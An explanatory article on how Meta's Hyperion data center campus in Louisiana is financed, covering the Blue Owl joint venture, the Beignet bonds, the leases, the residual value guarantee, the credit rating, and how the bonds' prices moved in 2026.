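# Meta and Blue Owl's Hyperion data center joint venture in Louisiana, and the Beignet bonds that paid for it

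## The campus, the partners and the flow of money

Hyperion is a data center campus that Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, is building in Richland Parish, in rural northeastern Louisiana. A data center houses large numbers of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Meta wants to use Hyperion to train large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Singh and Soni of Reuters reported that its planned computing capacity is more than 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

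Meta owns a minority stake in the campus. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, to build and own Hyperion at a cost of about $27 billion. Beignet Investor LLC, a company on Blue Owl's side of the deal, raised most of the money by selling $27.3 billion of bonds. Meta will rent the finished campus and has guaranteed part of its value. Meta presents itself as a tenant and minority owner, but bond investors relied largely on its credit, and critics argue that the debt is effectively Meta's.

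### Why Meta used outside capital

Large technology companies have traditionally paid for their data centers directly, Sharon Goldman writes in *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (Fortune, 2025). Spending has since grown, and Morgan Stanley estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave and their peers would spend $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

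Meta also sold $30 billion of its own bonds in October 2025, which roughly doubled its debt, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Matt Wirz. Susan Stevens Miller (2026), a lawyer for two nonprofit groups that contested the project's power supply plan, attached the article to her *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*.

Sean McDevitt, a consultant whose firm advised Meta on the deal, told Goldman that outside capital works like a mortgage, which lets a buyer afford a bigger house than they could with cash. The comparison explains Meta's extra spending power but not the ownership, because a household with a mortgage owns the house and owes the debt, whereas Meta owns a fifth of Hyperion and is not the borrower. Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Singh and Soni that Meta gives up part of its ownership, keeps its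 capital for other projects and takes on less debt in case the AI boom ends badly. His explanation is closer to the actual terms.

Meta also wanted to keep the debt off its books. In *Hyperion irony* (2026), the capital markets trade publication IFR observed that Meta does not seem to have so much debt that it would need aggressive accounting, and that it paid more to borrow this way than it pays on its own bonds. Meta probably could have financed Hyperion itself, but it paid extra for flexibility and the accounting treatment.

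### The parties and the companies between them

Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of the joint venture and Meta owns 20 percent. Meta (2025) announced that each side would pay its share of the development costs. Meta also manages the construction, will manage the property and will be the tenant. Blue Owl mainly provides money, but it has some background in data centers because it bought IPI Partners, an investment firm that managed them for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

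Blue Owl's funds are connected to the campus through several special-purpose vehicles, which are companies with no other business. Owners set up such a company to hold one asset or borrow for one project, so that its debts are legally separate from theirs. If the project fails, lenders can pursue the vehicle and anyone who has given them a guarantee, but they generally have no claim on the owners' other property. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026) sets out the chain of companies, drawing on S&P Global Ratings and the Financial Times. The Alliance is one of Miller's clients and a critic of the project, but the chain is not in dispute.

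| Company | Owner | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Beignet Pledgor LLC | Blue Owl's funds | Owns Beignet |
| Beignet Investor LLC (Beignet) | Beignet Pledgor | Issued the bonds; holds 80 percent of the venture |
| Project Beignet Holdings LLC (the venture) | Beignet, 80 percent; Meta, 20 percent | Owns Laidley |
| Laidley LLC | The venture | Owns the campus, leases it out and pays for its power |
| Pelican Leap LLC | Meta | Rents the campus |

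Laidley was originally a Meta subsidiary and handled the early permits and construction. Once the campus opens, Pelican Leap will pay rent to Laidley. The rent left after expenses will go to the venture and then to Beignet, which will use it to pay the bondholders.

The similar names have often caused confusion. Wirz and Miller both call Beignet the joint venture, and IFR has described it as jointly owned by Meta and Blue Owl. Meta owns part of the joint venture, which is one step below Beignet in the ownership chain, but no part of Beignet itself, which issued the bonds. Meta's argument that the debt belongs to someone else starts from this separation.

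A bond is a loan that the borrower divides into pieces and sells to investors, who can usually resell them. The borrower pays interest and returns the principal by a fixed date, which is 2049 for Beignet's bonds. Morgan Stanley was the sole bookrunner, the bank that markets a bond and collects the orders. It was also the exclusive financial adviser to Meta, the future tenant. The largest buyer was PIMCO, a bond investment firm owned by the German insurer Allianz. It bought $18 billion of the bonds, according to Wirz.

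Investors usually check a bond's credit rating before they buy it. The rating is a specialist agency's grade of how likely the borrower is to pay in full and on time. S&P, one of the three main agencies, gave Beignet's bonds an A+, the fifth-highest grade on its scale. That is remarkably high for a new company whose only asset is a stake in an unfinished campus, and S&P's reasoning depended heavily on Meta.

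A company that controls another entity must consolidate it, which means including that entity's assets and debts on its own balance sheet. Meta concluded that it does not control the venture. In its annual report, as quoted by IFR, Meta stated that it lacks "the power to direct the activities that most significantly impact the venture's economic performance." Its balance sheet therefore shows neither the whole campus nor the bonds.

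### From the first plan to the signed deal

Meta announced the campus in December 2024 as a $10 billion project on 2,250 acres. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the site would eventually reach 5 gigawatts.

Beignet registered as a company in Delaware on August 20, 2025. On the same day, the Louisiana Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, approved three gas-fired power plants that the utility Entergy Louisiana had proposed for the campus. Miller argues from the timing that Meta and Blue Owl were reworking the project's ownership while the commission was still considering the older plan. The registration date alone is weak evidence, but Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), published on September 5, described a bidding war that had already taken place among lenders over $26 billion of debt,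 with a guarantee from Meta as the main attraction. Lenders do not reach that stage on a deal of this size in sixteen days, so Miller is very likely right that talks were under way before the vote. Her filing does not establish whether Entergy knew about them.

S&P published a preliminary rating on October 16. The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reported the 80/20 split and the approximate amounts. Meta announced the venture on October 21.

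### Following the $27 billion

The budget is about $27 billion. If the partners pay in proportion to their stakes, Beignet will contribute $21.6 billion and Meta $5.4 billion over the years of construction.

Meta says that it contributed land and unfinished construction works to the venture at the start, that Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and that the venture then paid Meta about $3 billion in cash. The payment probably reimbursed Meta for having already put more into the site than a 20 percent owner needed to at that point.

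Meta's announcement gave no value for the land and construction work. Wirz reported that Meta kept its 20 percent in return for $1.3 billion it had already spent. That figure is more likely to be the amount left in the project after the payout than Meta's total spending. If it were the total, Meta would have received more than twice what it had spent and still kept a fifth of the campus. As a rough check, if $7 billion bought 80 percent of the venture's opening capital, the other 20 percent would be worth $1.75 billion, which is in the same range.

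Press accounts differ more widely on how much Blue Owl put in. Singh and Soni repeat Meta's figure of $7 billion, Wirz gives about $3 billion, and Bloomberg Law reported about $2.5 billion of equity, which is money that investors put in as owners, not lenders. These figures are compatible because they measure the money at different points in the chain. Beignet collects equity from Blue Owl's funds, borrows from bondholders, and passes the money on to the venture, where all of it counts as the Blue Owl side's contribution. Meta announced that debt would fund part of the capital Blue Owl raised. If the funds paid in all of their $2.5 billion to $3 billion at the outset, then $4 billion or more of the opening $7 billion came from the bonds.

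If more than half of the $7 billion cash contribution was borrowed, it is probably a coincidence that Blue Owl's Digital Infrastructure Fund III had raised the same amount by May 2025. The Alliance for Affordable Energy treats the match as a clue that this fund owns Beignet. The fund may well be an investor, since Blue Owl's co-chief executive has named it as one of the firm's main vehicles for such assets.

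The reported size of the deal varies for a similar reason. The $26 billion reported in early September was an estimate of the debt before the terms were final. The $27 billion in Meta's announcement is the construction budget. The bonds came to $27.3 billion, which is close to the budget only by chance. Adding $2.5 billion of equity gives the "almost $30 billion" that Bloomberg Law reported.

Beignet owes the venture $21.6 billion under the budget but borrowed $27.3 billion. Neither Meta's announcement nor the accounts by Wirz and Goldman explain what the extra $5.7 billion pays for.

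Interest during construction most likely explains the gap. The bonds carry interest of 6.58 percent, or about $1.8 billion a year on the full amount, and there is no rent to cover it until Meta's leases begin in 2029. A little over three years of interest comes to about $5.7 billion, almost exactly the gap. Interest probably doesn't account for the gap so exactly, though, because Beignet can earn interest on cash it has not yet spent and would owe less if it received the bond money in stages. The equity must also be accounted for, perhaps by fees and reserves. The bonds' offering documents would be the place to check.

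### What the budget covers

Meta described the $27 billion as the cost of "the buildings and long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure." The list does not include chips or servers, so the venture is not paying for them, and Meta will presumably have to buy them itself.

Doing so could be very expensive. Wirz reported that Elon Musk's company xAI needed $18 billion just to buy the 300,000 chips for its second data center in Tennessee. The split also means that if Meta moved out, the venture would be left with buildings and electrical equipment. These last a long time but would be worth much less if nobody else needed a data center of that size in rural Louisiana.

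### The expansion to 5 gigawatts

The October 2025 financing covers only the first part of what Meta now plans. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* puts the campus financed by the bonds at 2.064 gigawatts. In early 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had quietly bought another 1,400 acres, and then that plans for the site had grown from three gas-fired power plants to ten.

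Meta confirmed the expansion on July 13, 2026. In *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, the state agency Louisiana Economic Development gave the new size as 5 gigawatts and nearly 10 million square feet, up from the 4 million square feet Meta had planned in 2024.

The $50 billion is almost certainly a total that includes the earlier spending, although a heading on a Louisiana Economic Development web page calls it "an Additional $50 Billion." The text below the heading omits the word "additional," and in the agency's press release its secretary, Susan Bourgeois, described a fivefold increase on the $10 billion originally announced. The Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026) also treats the figure as a total.

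The state did not specify whether the $50 billion includes computers, so the cost of the expansion can't be found by subtracting $27 billion from it. The state also did not say who will finance the new buildings. Its announcement does not mention Blue Owl or the venture, so there is no basis for assuming that Beignet's bondholders are paying for the other 3 gigawatts, or that Meta will use the same structure again.

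The campus is still under construction. Meta had thousands of workers on site in October 2025, and by July 2026 it had signed more than $1.6 billion of contracts with Louisiana companies. The state expects 7,500 construction jobs at the peak. Meta's first leases start in 2029. About 2 gigawatts should be running by 2030, and the full campus is planned for around 2032.

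## Meta's position: what it rents, what it guarantees and why

Meta argues that the venture provides computing capacity quickly and lets the company leave if its needs change. When it announced the deal, Meta said that Blue Owl would bring "substantial capital at scale" and that Meta would contribute 15 years of experience building and running data centers. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to the US securities regulator for the period ending March 31, 2026, Meta wrote that the venture gives it "strategic optionality and flexibility" as AI markets and technologies develop.

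In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), an analyst asked Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, how investors should think about the company's off-balance-sheet obligations from Hyperion and from a newer venture with the investment firm BlackRock. Li replied that such partnerships give Meta "flexibility to evaluate every four years what our ongoing compute needs are." She was fairly confident that Meta would find good uses for the computing capacity it was building in 2026 and 2027, but much less sure about 2028 and beyond.

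The argument from speed is weaker. Construction was well underway before Blue Owl's funds joined, and Meta is still managing it, so the venture's contribution was money. Meta already had plenty, with about $81 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March 2026 and $32 billion brought in by its operations in the previous three months. Blue Owl's capital may have helped Meta build other sites sooner, but Li said that for capacity in 2026 and 2027 Meta was turning to cloud companies, which rent out computers that are already running or soon will be.

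### Four-year leases

Meta has committed to pay about $12.31 billion in rent over the initial four-year terms of its leases, which start in 2029. That averages roughly $3.1 billion a year. Meta can then renew each lease for a total of up to 20 years.

If a lease begins in 2029 and Meta renews it four years at a time, Meta would have to decide in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045 whether to stay. The lease would end in 2049, the year Beignet's bonds mature. Each property has its own lease, so the dates may differ between buildings, and Meta might be able to give up some buildings and keep others.

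Four years is a short commitment for a building of this kind. Some of Meta's other leases that had not yet started in March 2026 run for as long as 30 years. A fixed 20-year lease on Hyperion at the same average rent would have committed Meta to about $62 billion, five times as much.

The flexibility comes late, however. Li is unsure how much capacity Meta will need from 2028 on, but Meta has already promised to pay rent until about 2033. If it needs less capacity in 2029, it will still owe about four years of rent. Its quarterly report refers to a decision to "terminate or not renew a lease," so Meta may be able to end a lease early, but it has not disclosed what that would cost.

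Hyperion is also a small part of what Meta has promised to spend. Meta's leases that were not yet on its balance sheet rose from $182.9 billion in March to $355.7 billion by September 30, 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施*, 2026). Meta had another $454.5 billion of commitments that it cannot cancel, most of them for AI infrastructure (Rijo, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, 2026). Hyperion's first-term rent is about 3.5 percent of the lease total, so being able to leave that one campus gives Meta only limited control over its overall spending.

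### How the guarantee works

A four-year lease suits Meta but is too short to pay for the campus, which will cost about $27 billion. The first leases will bring in less than half of that, even before deducting expenses and interest. If Meta left in 2033, the owners would have to recover the rest from new tenants or a sale.

Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover part of the shortfall if Meta leaves and the property is worth less than an agreed amount. Some car leases have a similar term, under which the driver can return the car but must pay extra if it sells for less than the contract assumed. Meta described the guarantee as a way to "balance this optionality in a cost-efficient manner." Without it, investors would probably have demanded a longer lease or a higher return. S&P also relied on the guarantee when it rated the bonds.

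The agreed amount is the guarantee threshold. It starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. The other number that matters is fair value, which is roughly what the property would sell for in an orderly sale when Meta leaves. For each property, the most that Meta would have to pay is:

**Maximum payment = guarantee threshold − fair value, or zero if fair value is higher**

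If Meta left the whole campus when the threshold was $25 billion and the campus was worth $10 billion (both figures are invented), it would owe the venture up to $15 billion. It would owe nothing if the campus were worth $30 billion, and up to $25 billion if the campus were worthless.

The formula applies to each property separately, so Meta could owe a payment even if some buildings on the campus were valuable. If Meta left two buildings, each with a threshold of $3 billion, and one was worth $4 billion and the other $1 billion, it would owe up to $2 billion on the second. The extra value of the first would not reduce that amount. Under a single guarantee covering both buildings, Meta would owe at most $1 billion. The contracts might allow Meta to offset one building against the other, but Meta does not mention this in its description of the formula.

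The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, and so includes every point at which Meta can decline to renew its lease. The last of these is at the end of year 16. If Meta renews then, the lease runs to the end of year 20, with no further renewals.

Meta owes a payment only if "certain other conditions" are also met, and it has not disclosed them. It judged that a payment is not probable and has recorded no liability for one.

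### What the option to leave is worth

If Meta leaves, it saves future rent but may trigger the guarantee. If it renews, it pays rent for another four years, keeps the use of the campus and delays any guarantee payment until the threshold is lower.

The table compares the two choices after year 4. The property values and thresholds are invented, and the rent is assumed to stay at its first-term average. In the weak market, the campus falls in value from $10 billion to $8 billion between years 4 and 8, while the threshold falls from $25 billion to $20 billion. In the strong market, the campus's value stays above the threshold throughout.

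| Invented case | Cost of leaving after year 4 | Rent for years 5 to 8 | Cost of leaving after year 8 | Extra cost of staying four years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak market | $15 billion | $12.3 billion | $12 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Strong market | $0 | $12.3 billion | $0 | $12.3 billion |

In the strong market, Meta should stay only if four more years at Hyperion are worth the full rent. In the weak market, those years need to be worth only $9.3 billion, because staying also reduces the later guarantee payment by $3 billion. So the guarantee gives Meta a reason to renew just when other tenants would be hard to find. The calculation leaves out interest and the effects on Meta's 20 percent stake, but these would not change the basic incentive.

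The value of Meta's option to leave depends a great deal on why it wants to leave. If Meta's AI products disappoint while other companies still need data centers, Hyperion should keep much of its value and Meta could leave cheaply. If the whole industry has built too much, Meta is more likely to want to leave, but the campus will be worth less and the guarantee will cost Meta more. Li's argument about flexibility is much stronger in the first case.

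Meta might also keep the campus and sell the computing capacity it doesn't need. Li said in July 2026 that the market for computing was very strong and that Meta had received offers at multiples of what it had paid. If that were still true in 2033, selling capacity would be a good alternative to leaving. But a glut of computing capacity would hurt this business too. Meta has not disclosed whether its leases limit such sales.

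How good the deal looks also depends on what Meta would have done otherwise. The right to leave is valuable compared with a fixed 20-year lease. At the average first-term rent, a tenant with a fixed lease would still owe about $49 billion after year 4, although it would keep the use of the campus. Meta could leave for $15 billion in the hypothetical weak market.

The advantage over owning the campus is much smaller, since an owner can also leave by selling. An owner that had spent $27 billion on Hyperion and sold it for $10 billion would lose $17 billion. Under the guarantee, Meta would cover up to $15 billion of that loss, after already paying rent for four years. If the campus instead rose in value, most of the gain would go to Blue Owl's funds as majority owners.

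In return, Blue Owl's side provides 80 percent of the construction money. The guarantee also becomes less of a burden for Meta as the threshold falls. By year 12 or 16, the venture will have collected many years of rent, so Meta may be able to leave a campus that has lost much of its value and pay little or nothing.

### The $46 billion maximum

Meta reported that its maximum exposure to loss from the venture was $45.99 billion on March 31, 2026. It has filed two more quarterly reports since then, so the current figure may be different. Meta listed four components of the total and gave amounts for all but its future funding for construction, which is the remainder.

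| Component | Amount | When Meta would lose it |
|---|---:|---|
| Equity already invested | $2.37 billion | Its stake becomes worthless |
| Rent for the first lease terms | $12.31 billion | It pays rent but has no use for the campus |
| Residual value guarantee | About $28 billion | It leaves, the properties are worthless and the threshold has not fallen |
| Future construction funding | About $3.3 billion | It pays its remaining share and its stake becomes worthless |
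| **Total** | **$45.99 billion** | |

The estimate of future funding seems about right, since Meta's $5.4 billion share of the budget minus the $2.37 billion of equity is about $3 billion. Rounding in the guarantee figure could account for most of the gap between that and the estimate.

In the first three months of 2026, Meta's equity grew by $540 million from $1.83 billion, but the total rose by only $40 million from $45.95 billion. Meta was probably paying for construction it had already promised to fund, which moved money from its funding commitment to its equity.

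A maximum exposure adds up the worst outcomes, regardless of how likely they are. The guarantee makes up about 60 percent of Meta's total, and it would come due in full only if buildings with a large power supply were worth nothing. Meta is also unlikely to owe both the full $12.31 billion of rent and the full $28 billion guarantee, because the threshold will probably have fallen by the time it has paid four years of rent.

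An expected loss weights each possible loss by its probability. If there were a 10 percent chance that Meta would leave and owe $15 billion, and it otherwise owed nothing, the expected guarantee payment would be $1.5 billion. The 10 percent figure is invented, and Meta has not published its own estimate. Meta gets the use of a data center in exchange for its rent, so only the rent above the value of that use is a loss.

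Meta could probably survive even the worst case, since the full $28 billion was about a third of its cash and marketable securities in March 2026. But its other commitments have grown quickly since then, and an industry-wide slump that made Hyperion worthless would probably also damage the rest of Meta's AI business.

The maximum counts only the first four years of rent, so if Meta renews until year 20, it will pay the venture considerably more than $46 billion in total.

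### Construction overruns and delays

According to secondary accounts of the financing, Meta also promised to cover construction costs above 105 percent of the budget and to pay rent if construction is late. Meta's announcement and its March 2026 description of the venture mention neither promise, so both rest only on those accounts, and their exact wording is unknown.

The overrun promise could be expensive. With a budget of $27 billion, it would take effect once costs passed $28.35 billion. If the campus cost $32.4 billion, 20 percent more than planned, and the partners shared the first $1.35 billion of the overrun according to their stakes, Meta would pay $270 million of that for its 20 percent stake. It would also pay all of the remaining $4.05 billion, bringing its share of the overrun to 80 percent.

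Meta's reported maximum exposure doesn't seem to allow for this. The $3.3 billion of future funding is close to what Meta still owes under the original budget, so it leaves little room for overruns. If the secondary accounts are right, Meta could lose more than its stated maximum.

The cost of a delay would depend on how many buildings were late. Rent for the whole campus averages about $256 million a month over the first term. If Meta had to pay rent on unfinished buildings, the venture would still receive income during the delay.

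These promises are unusual for a tenant, but Meta is also managing the construction. Blue Owl's funds and the bondholders have little control over the building work, so they have good reason to want Meta to pay if it goes badly.

### What Meta has not disclosed

Meta has described the main terms of the leases and the guarantee without publishing the contracts. Its announcement and its March 2026 report leave out several terms that would affect the cost of leaving:

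- the rent for each property, and how it changes when Meta renews
- how quickly the guarantee threshold falls, and how the total is divided among the properties
- who determines fair value, and whether the venture must first try to find a buyer or a new tenant
- the other conditions for a guarantee payment
- how much notice Meta must give, and whether it can leave during a lease term
- whether Meta can sublet the buildings
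- how the venture would divide a guarantee payment between Beignet and Meta

The last of these could reduce Meta's bill. If the venture divided a $15 billion payment among its owners in proportion to their stakes, Meta would get $3 billion back. If the contracts require the venture to pay Beignet first, Meta might get nothing.

The threshold schedule and the renewal rent matter most for Li's argument. Meta will have a real choice by its second or third decision if the threshold falls quickly and the rent stays steady, but if the threshold falls slowly, leaving in a weak market could remain very expensive well into the 2040s.

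## The lenders' position: bonds that rest on Meta's credit

Beignet's bondholders won't be fully repaid until long after Meta's first leases end, so they depend on Meta's residual value guarantee as well as its rent. Investors therefore treated the bonds as close to Meta's own debt, although at first they charged at least a percentage point more interest than on that debt.

### The terms of the bonds

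Morgan Stanley set the terms of the $27.3 billion of bonds on October 16, 2025. They pay a coupon, or fixed annual interest, of 6.581 percent. Arroyo and Benitez reported in *Meta, Blue Owl seal $30 bn private capital deal* that the spread was about 225 basis points, meaning buyers would earn about 2.25 percentage points more than on US Treasury bonds of similar length. Final repayment is due on May 30, 2049, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), a wiki page that compiles accounts of the deal.

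Of the roughly $1.8 billion of interest in the first full year, each percentage point accounts for about $273 million.

Beignet will repay the principal gradually, as with a mortgage. Most companies with high credit ratings repay a bond's principal in one payment at the end, and often need a new loan to do so. According to MTS, one buyer called the gradual repayment "an extremely attractive feature" because investors would get money back even if data centers later ran into trouble.

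The repayment schedule is not public. If Beignet made equal annual payments over the 20 years from 2029 to 2049, each would be about $2.5 billion, and the average dollar of principal would be outstanding for about 16 years.

Beignet sold the bonds under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell securities to large institutions without registering them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Buyers must hold at least $100 million of securities, according to Bisnow. Such sales are common. The Information cites an estimate that the investment-grade part of this market totals $3.5 trillion, compared with $8 trillion of registered bonds. Beignet's offering documents are confidential, so outsiders know the terms mainly from S&P and the press.

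### Why S&P gave the bonds an A+

S&P gave the bonds a preliminary rating of A+, one step below Meta's own AA-. The outlook was stable, meaning that S&P did not expect to change the rating soon.

S&P rated the bonds using its method for project finance, in which lenders depend on the income of a single project. Proximo's *Meta and Blue Owl's Hyperion* (2025) called the deal's allocation of risk "pure project finance." Lenders to an ordinary project worry about finding customers, finishing construction and reselling the property. At Hyperion, Meta is the customer, reportedly covers large construction overruns and guarantees part of the property's value. An analysis of the project therefore depends on Meta's credit.

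The law firm Clifford Chance, which advised on the financing, reached a similar conclusion. Its briefing *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) lists Hyperion among deals in which "the bond tracks the tenant's own credit." It explains that rating agencies give little or no weight to lease renewals the tenant can decline, so a bond should normally be repayable within the initial lease. Hyperion's first leases end about 16 years before the bonds mature, so the residual value guarantee has to make up for the missing years.

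According to MTS, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan wrote that the guarantee exceeds the outstanding debt at every measurement date. The opening figures fit this, since the guarantee threshold starts at about $28 billion and Beignet borrowed $27.3 billion.

However, Meta would make any guarantee payment to the venture, and Beignet owns only 80 percent of the venture. Eighty percent of $28 billion is $22.4 billion, which is $4.9 billion less than the bonds. The guarantee therefore covers the bondholders in full only if the venture pays Beignet before it pays Meta. Miller, summarizing Wirz's article, writes that the proceeds of a sale would go to bondholders first and that Meta would make up any shortfall. That suggests Beignet has priority, but Miller treats Beignet and the venture as the same company, so her account doesn't settle the question.

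#### How much income there is to pay the debt

Lenders to a project also look at its debt service coverage ratio, the cash available for debt payments divided by the interest and principal due. Beignet's ratio is reportedly about 1.12, so its income could fall by about 11 percent before it had too little to cover its payments. That is a thin margin compared with the ratio of 1.4 to 1.5 that MTS says lenders typically want from a power plant that sells electricity on the open market.

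The 1.12 ratio comes from a Substack writer's reconstruction of S&P's report, but it is plausible given the known rent. Meta's rent averages about $3.1 billion a year over the first term, and Beignet's 80 percent share is about $2.5 billion. That would only just cover equal annual debt payments. But if the rent and the debt payments both rose by 2 percent a year, Beignet's share would cover the payments about 1.12 times throughout. The actual rent increases are unknown.

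The coverage ratio explains little of the A+ rating. The rating agency KBRA gave a BBB, four steps lower, to $14 billion of notes for a Michigan data center with a slightly better average ratio of 1.14. The tenant there is almost certainly the software company Oracle, whose credit is much weaker than Meta's. The ratings come from different agencies, but the comparison supports Clifford Chance's view that the tenant matters most.

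#### Only one rating

Only S&P rated the Hyperion bonds. The Alliance for Affordable Energy calls this unusual for a major corporate bond, since companies generally use several ratings to attract investors.

IFR suspects the reason was Moody's, which in February 2026 criticized how large technology companies disclose such deals. But Moody's was concerned that Meta and its peers might owe more than their accounts showed. That is a reason to be stricter about Meta's debt, but it has little bearing on whether Beignet can repay its bonds. Fitch and KBRA later rated bonds for a very similar Meta project in Texas AA-, one step above S&P's grade for the Hyperion bonds, so a second agency might have rated Hyperion just as highly.

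S&P's rating appears unchanged. *Meta's AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared* (Wise, 2026) still listed it as A+ in September 2026.

### PIMCO and the other buyers

Asset managers and infrastructure lenders competed to join the deal. PIMCO became the anchor investor, a buyer whose large commitment makes the sale more certain. It bought $18 billion of the bonds, about two-thirds of the total. PIMCO bought them for funds and accounts it manages, according to its law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2025).

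Goldman reported that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought more than $3 billion of the bonds. Together, the two firms took at least 77 percent. Some of BlackRock's share went into its iShares exchange-traded funds, which are open to small investors. Many of them may therefore own a little of Hyperion's debt, although the private sale kept them from buying the bonds directly.

The bonds' price rose above 110 cents on the dollar within days. PIMCO had a paper gain of about $2 billion and had already sold more than $1 billion of bonds, according to Walter-Warner's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta's data center debt*. The trading firm Citadel Securities used its own money to handle trades as large as $500 million.

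### Why the bonds paid more than Meta's own

Meta sold its own bonds two weeks after Beignet did. GlobalCapital's *Bond Deals of the Year* (2025) lists coupons of 5.5 percent on the bonds due in 2045 and 5.625 percent on those due in 2055. A Meta bond due in 2049 would probably have paid about 5.55 percent, roughly one percentage point less than Beignet's. On $27.3 billion, that difference comes to about $280 million a year in extra interest.

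The true gap was probably somewhat larger. Beignet repays its bonds gradually, so they are comparable to shorter-term bonds, and Meta paid only 4.875 percent on its bonds due in 2035. A 16-year Meta bond might have paid about 5.3 percent, which would make the gap closer to 1.3 points.

Treasury bonds of similar length yielded about 4.3 percent, so about two-thirds of Beignet's yield was the going rate for lending to the US government for that long. Goldman therefore overstated the danger when she described the yield as closer to that of "junk" bonds, which rating agencies consider risky.

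The lower rating explains only a small part of the yield gap with Meta. Clifford Chance compares two other data center bonds from the same sponsor, which were rated one step apart and had yields about 0.2 percentage points apart. Other differences between the deals may also have affected their yields, but a single step in rating is unlikely to account for a full point.

Buyers could also have wanted extra yield because the bonds were complicated and might be hard to resell. Besides Meta itself, an investor has to study the leases, the construction promises and the conditions on the guarantee, which could leave bondholders with a loss even if Meta kept every promise. Fewer institutions can buy these bonds than Meta's own, and some of those require ratings from two agencies. But PIMCO quickly found buyers for more than $1 billion of the bonds, so resale was not a serious problem at the start.

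Underpricing was probably the largest cause. At a price of 110, the bonds yielded only about 5.6 percent, assuming equal annual repayments from 2029. Most of the yield gap with Meta's bonds disappeared within days, although the contracts, the rating and the guarantee had not changed. If buyers had needed an extra percentage point of yield for the complexity or the guarantee's conditions, they would not have paid 110.

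PIMCO's bargaining power helps explain the low initial price. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that PIMCO demanded a higher yield and guarantees in return for committing $18 billion. Citing Bloomberg, 杨 reported in October 2026 (*报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*) that PIMCO paid clearly less than the official price. If so, each cent on the dollar of discount would have been worth $180 million on an $18 billion purchase. 杨 wrongly dates the deal to 2024 but correctly identifies it as the Louisiana project.

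A 10-point rise on the whole issue was worth about $2.7 billion to the first buyers. Meta probably bears most of the cost of the low price, because its rent has to cover the interest. In return, it had a firm commitment for most of a record-sized sale. Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) describes the Hyperion sale as easy for Meta, and it was easy to complete, though not cheap.

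### The fall in price during 2026

The early gains did not last. The yields below are estimates that again assume equal annual repayments from 2029.

| Date | Price, in cents on the dollar | Approximate yield |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 16, 2025 | 100 | 6.6% |
| Later in October 2025 | 110 | 5.6% |
| Late July 2026 | 96 | 7.0% |
| September 22, 2026 | 94.4 | 7.2% |

Because the coupon is fixed, the price falls when buyers want a higher yield. An investor who bought at 100 and held until September 22 lost 5.6 cents on the price but earned about 6 cents of interest, roughly breaking even. One who bought at 110 lost about 9 percent, even after interest.

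The September price was a record low, set on a day when Meta's shares rose by as much as 9 percent. Wise treats the contrast as a warning, but shareholders and bondholders can reasonably react differently to the same plans. Shareholders profit if Meta's AI products do very well, while bondholders will receive the same interest and principal however well they do, and are less secure if Meta borrows more.

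Meta's own borrowing also became more expensive. In April 2026, it sold another $25 billion of bonds, nearly all at higher spreads than in October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Orders peaked at $96 billion, down from about $125 billion for the earlier sale. 杨 reported that by October, the cost of insuring Meta's debt against default had reached a record.

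The fall in Beignet's bonds is therefore consistent with the claim that they are nearly Meta debt. A stricter test would compare their yield with the yield on Meta's existing bonds on the same day. If the gap had widened a lot, investors would be worrying about the structure as well as about Meta.

Oracle's Michigan bonds had fallen from 98.7 cents on the dollar to about 88 by October, nearly twice as far as the Beignet bonds had fallen from their issue price by late September. Both deals finance a data center for a single large tenant, so this rough comparison suggests that investors were paying close attention to which company owed the rent.

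#### PIMCO's sales

Wise calculated that an $18 billion position bought at face value would have shown a paper loss of about $1 billion in September. PIMCO's actual loss was probably much smaller, if it had one. According to 杨, PIMCO sold about $3 billion of the bonds within six to eight months, while they traded above face value, and regulatory filings show that it has now cut its position by about half.

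Half of $18 billion is $9 billion, so the $3 billion of sales accounts for only a third of the reduction. PIMCO may have sold more later, or the filings may cover only some of its funds.

The sales are weak evidence that PIMCO doubts Meta's ability to pay. Two-thirds of one bond issue is a very large position, and most managers would want to reduce it after a 10 percent gain. PIMCO remains one of the largest holders. But it had become more selective about AI debt in general, turning down several big AI financings in 2026, including an $11 billion junk bond from the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

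PIMCO has since become more optimistic about prices. In November it said that spreads on AI infrastructure bonds could narrow as construction slowed and companies issued less debt, according to 观点新媒体's *Pimco：数据中心建设放缓 AI债券利差或收窄* (2026). This is plausible if prices fell because of an excess of new bonds, but PIMCO would profit from such a recovery. A slowdown caused by weak demand for computing could instead hurt the bonds, because Meta would then be more likely to leave Hyperion.

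### The El Paso bonds

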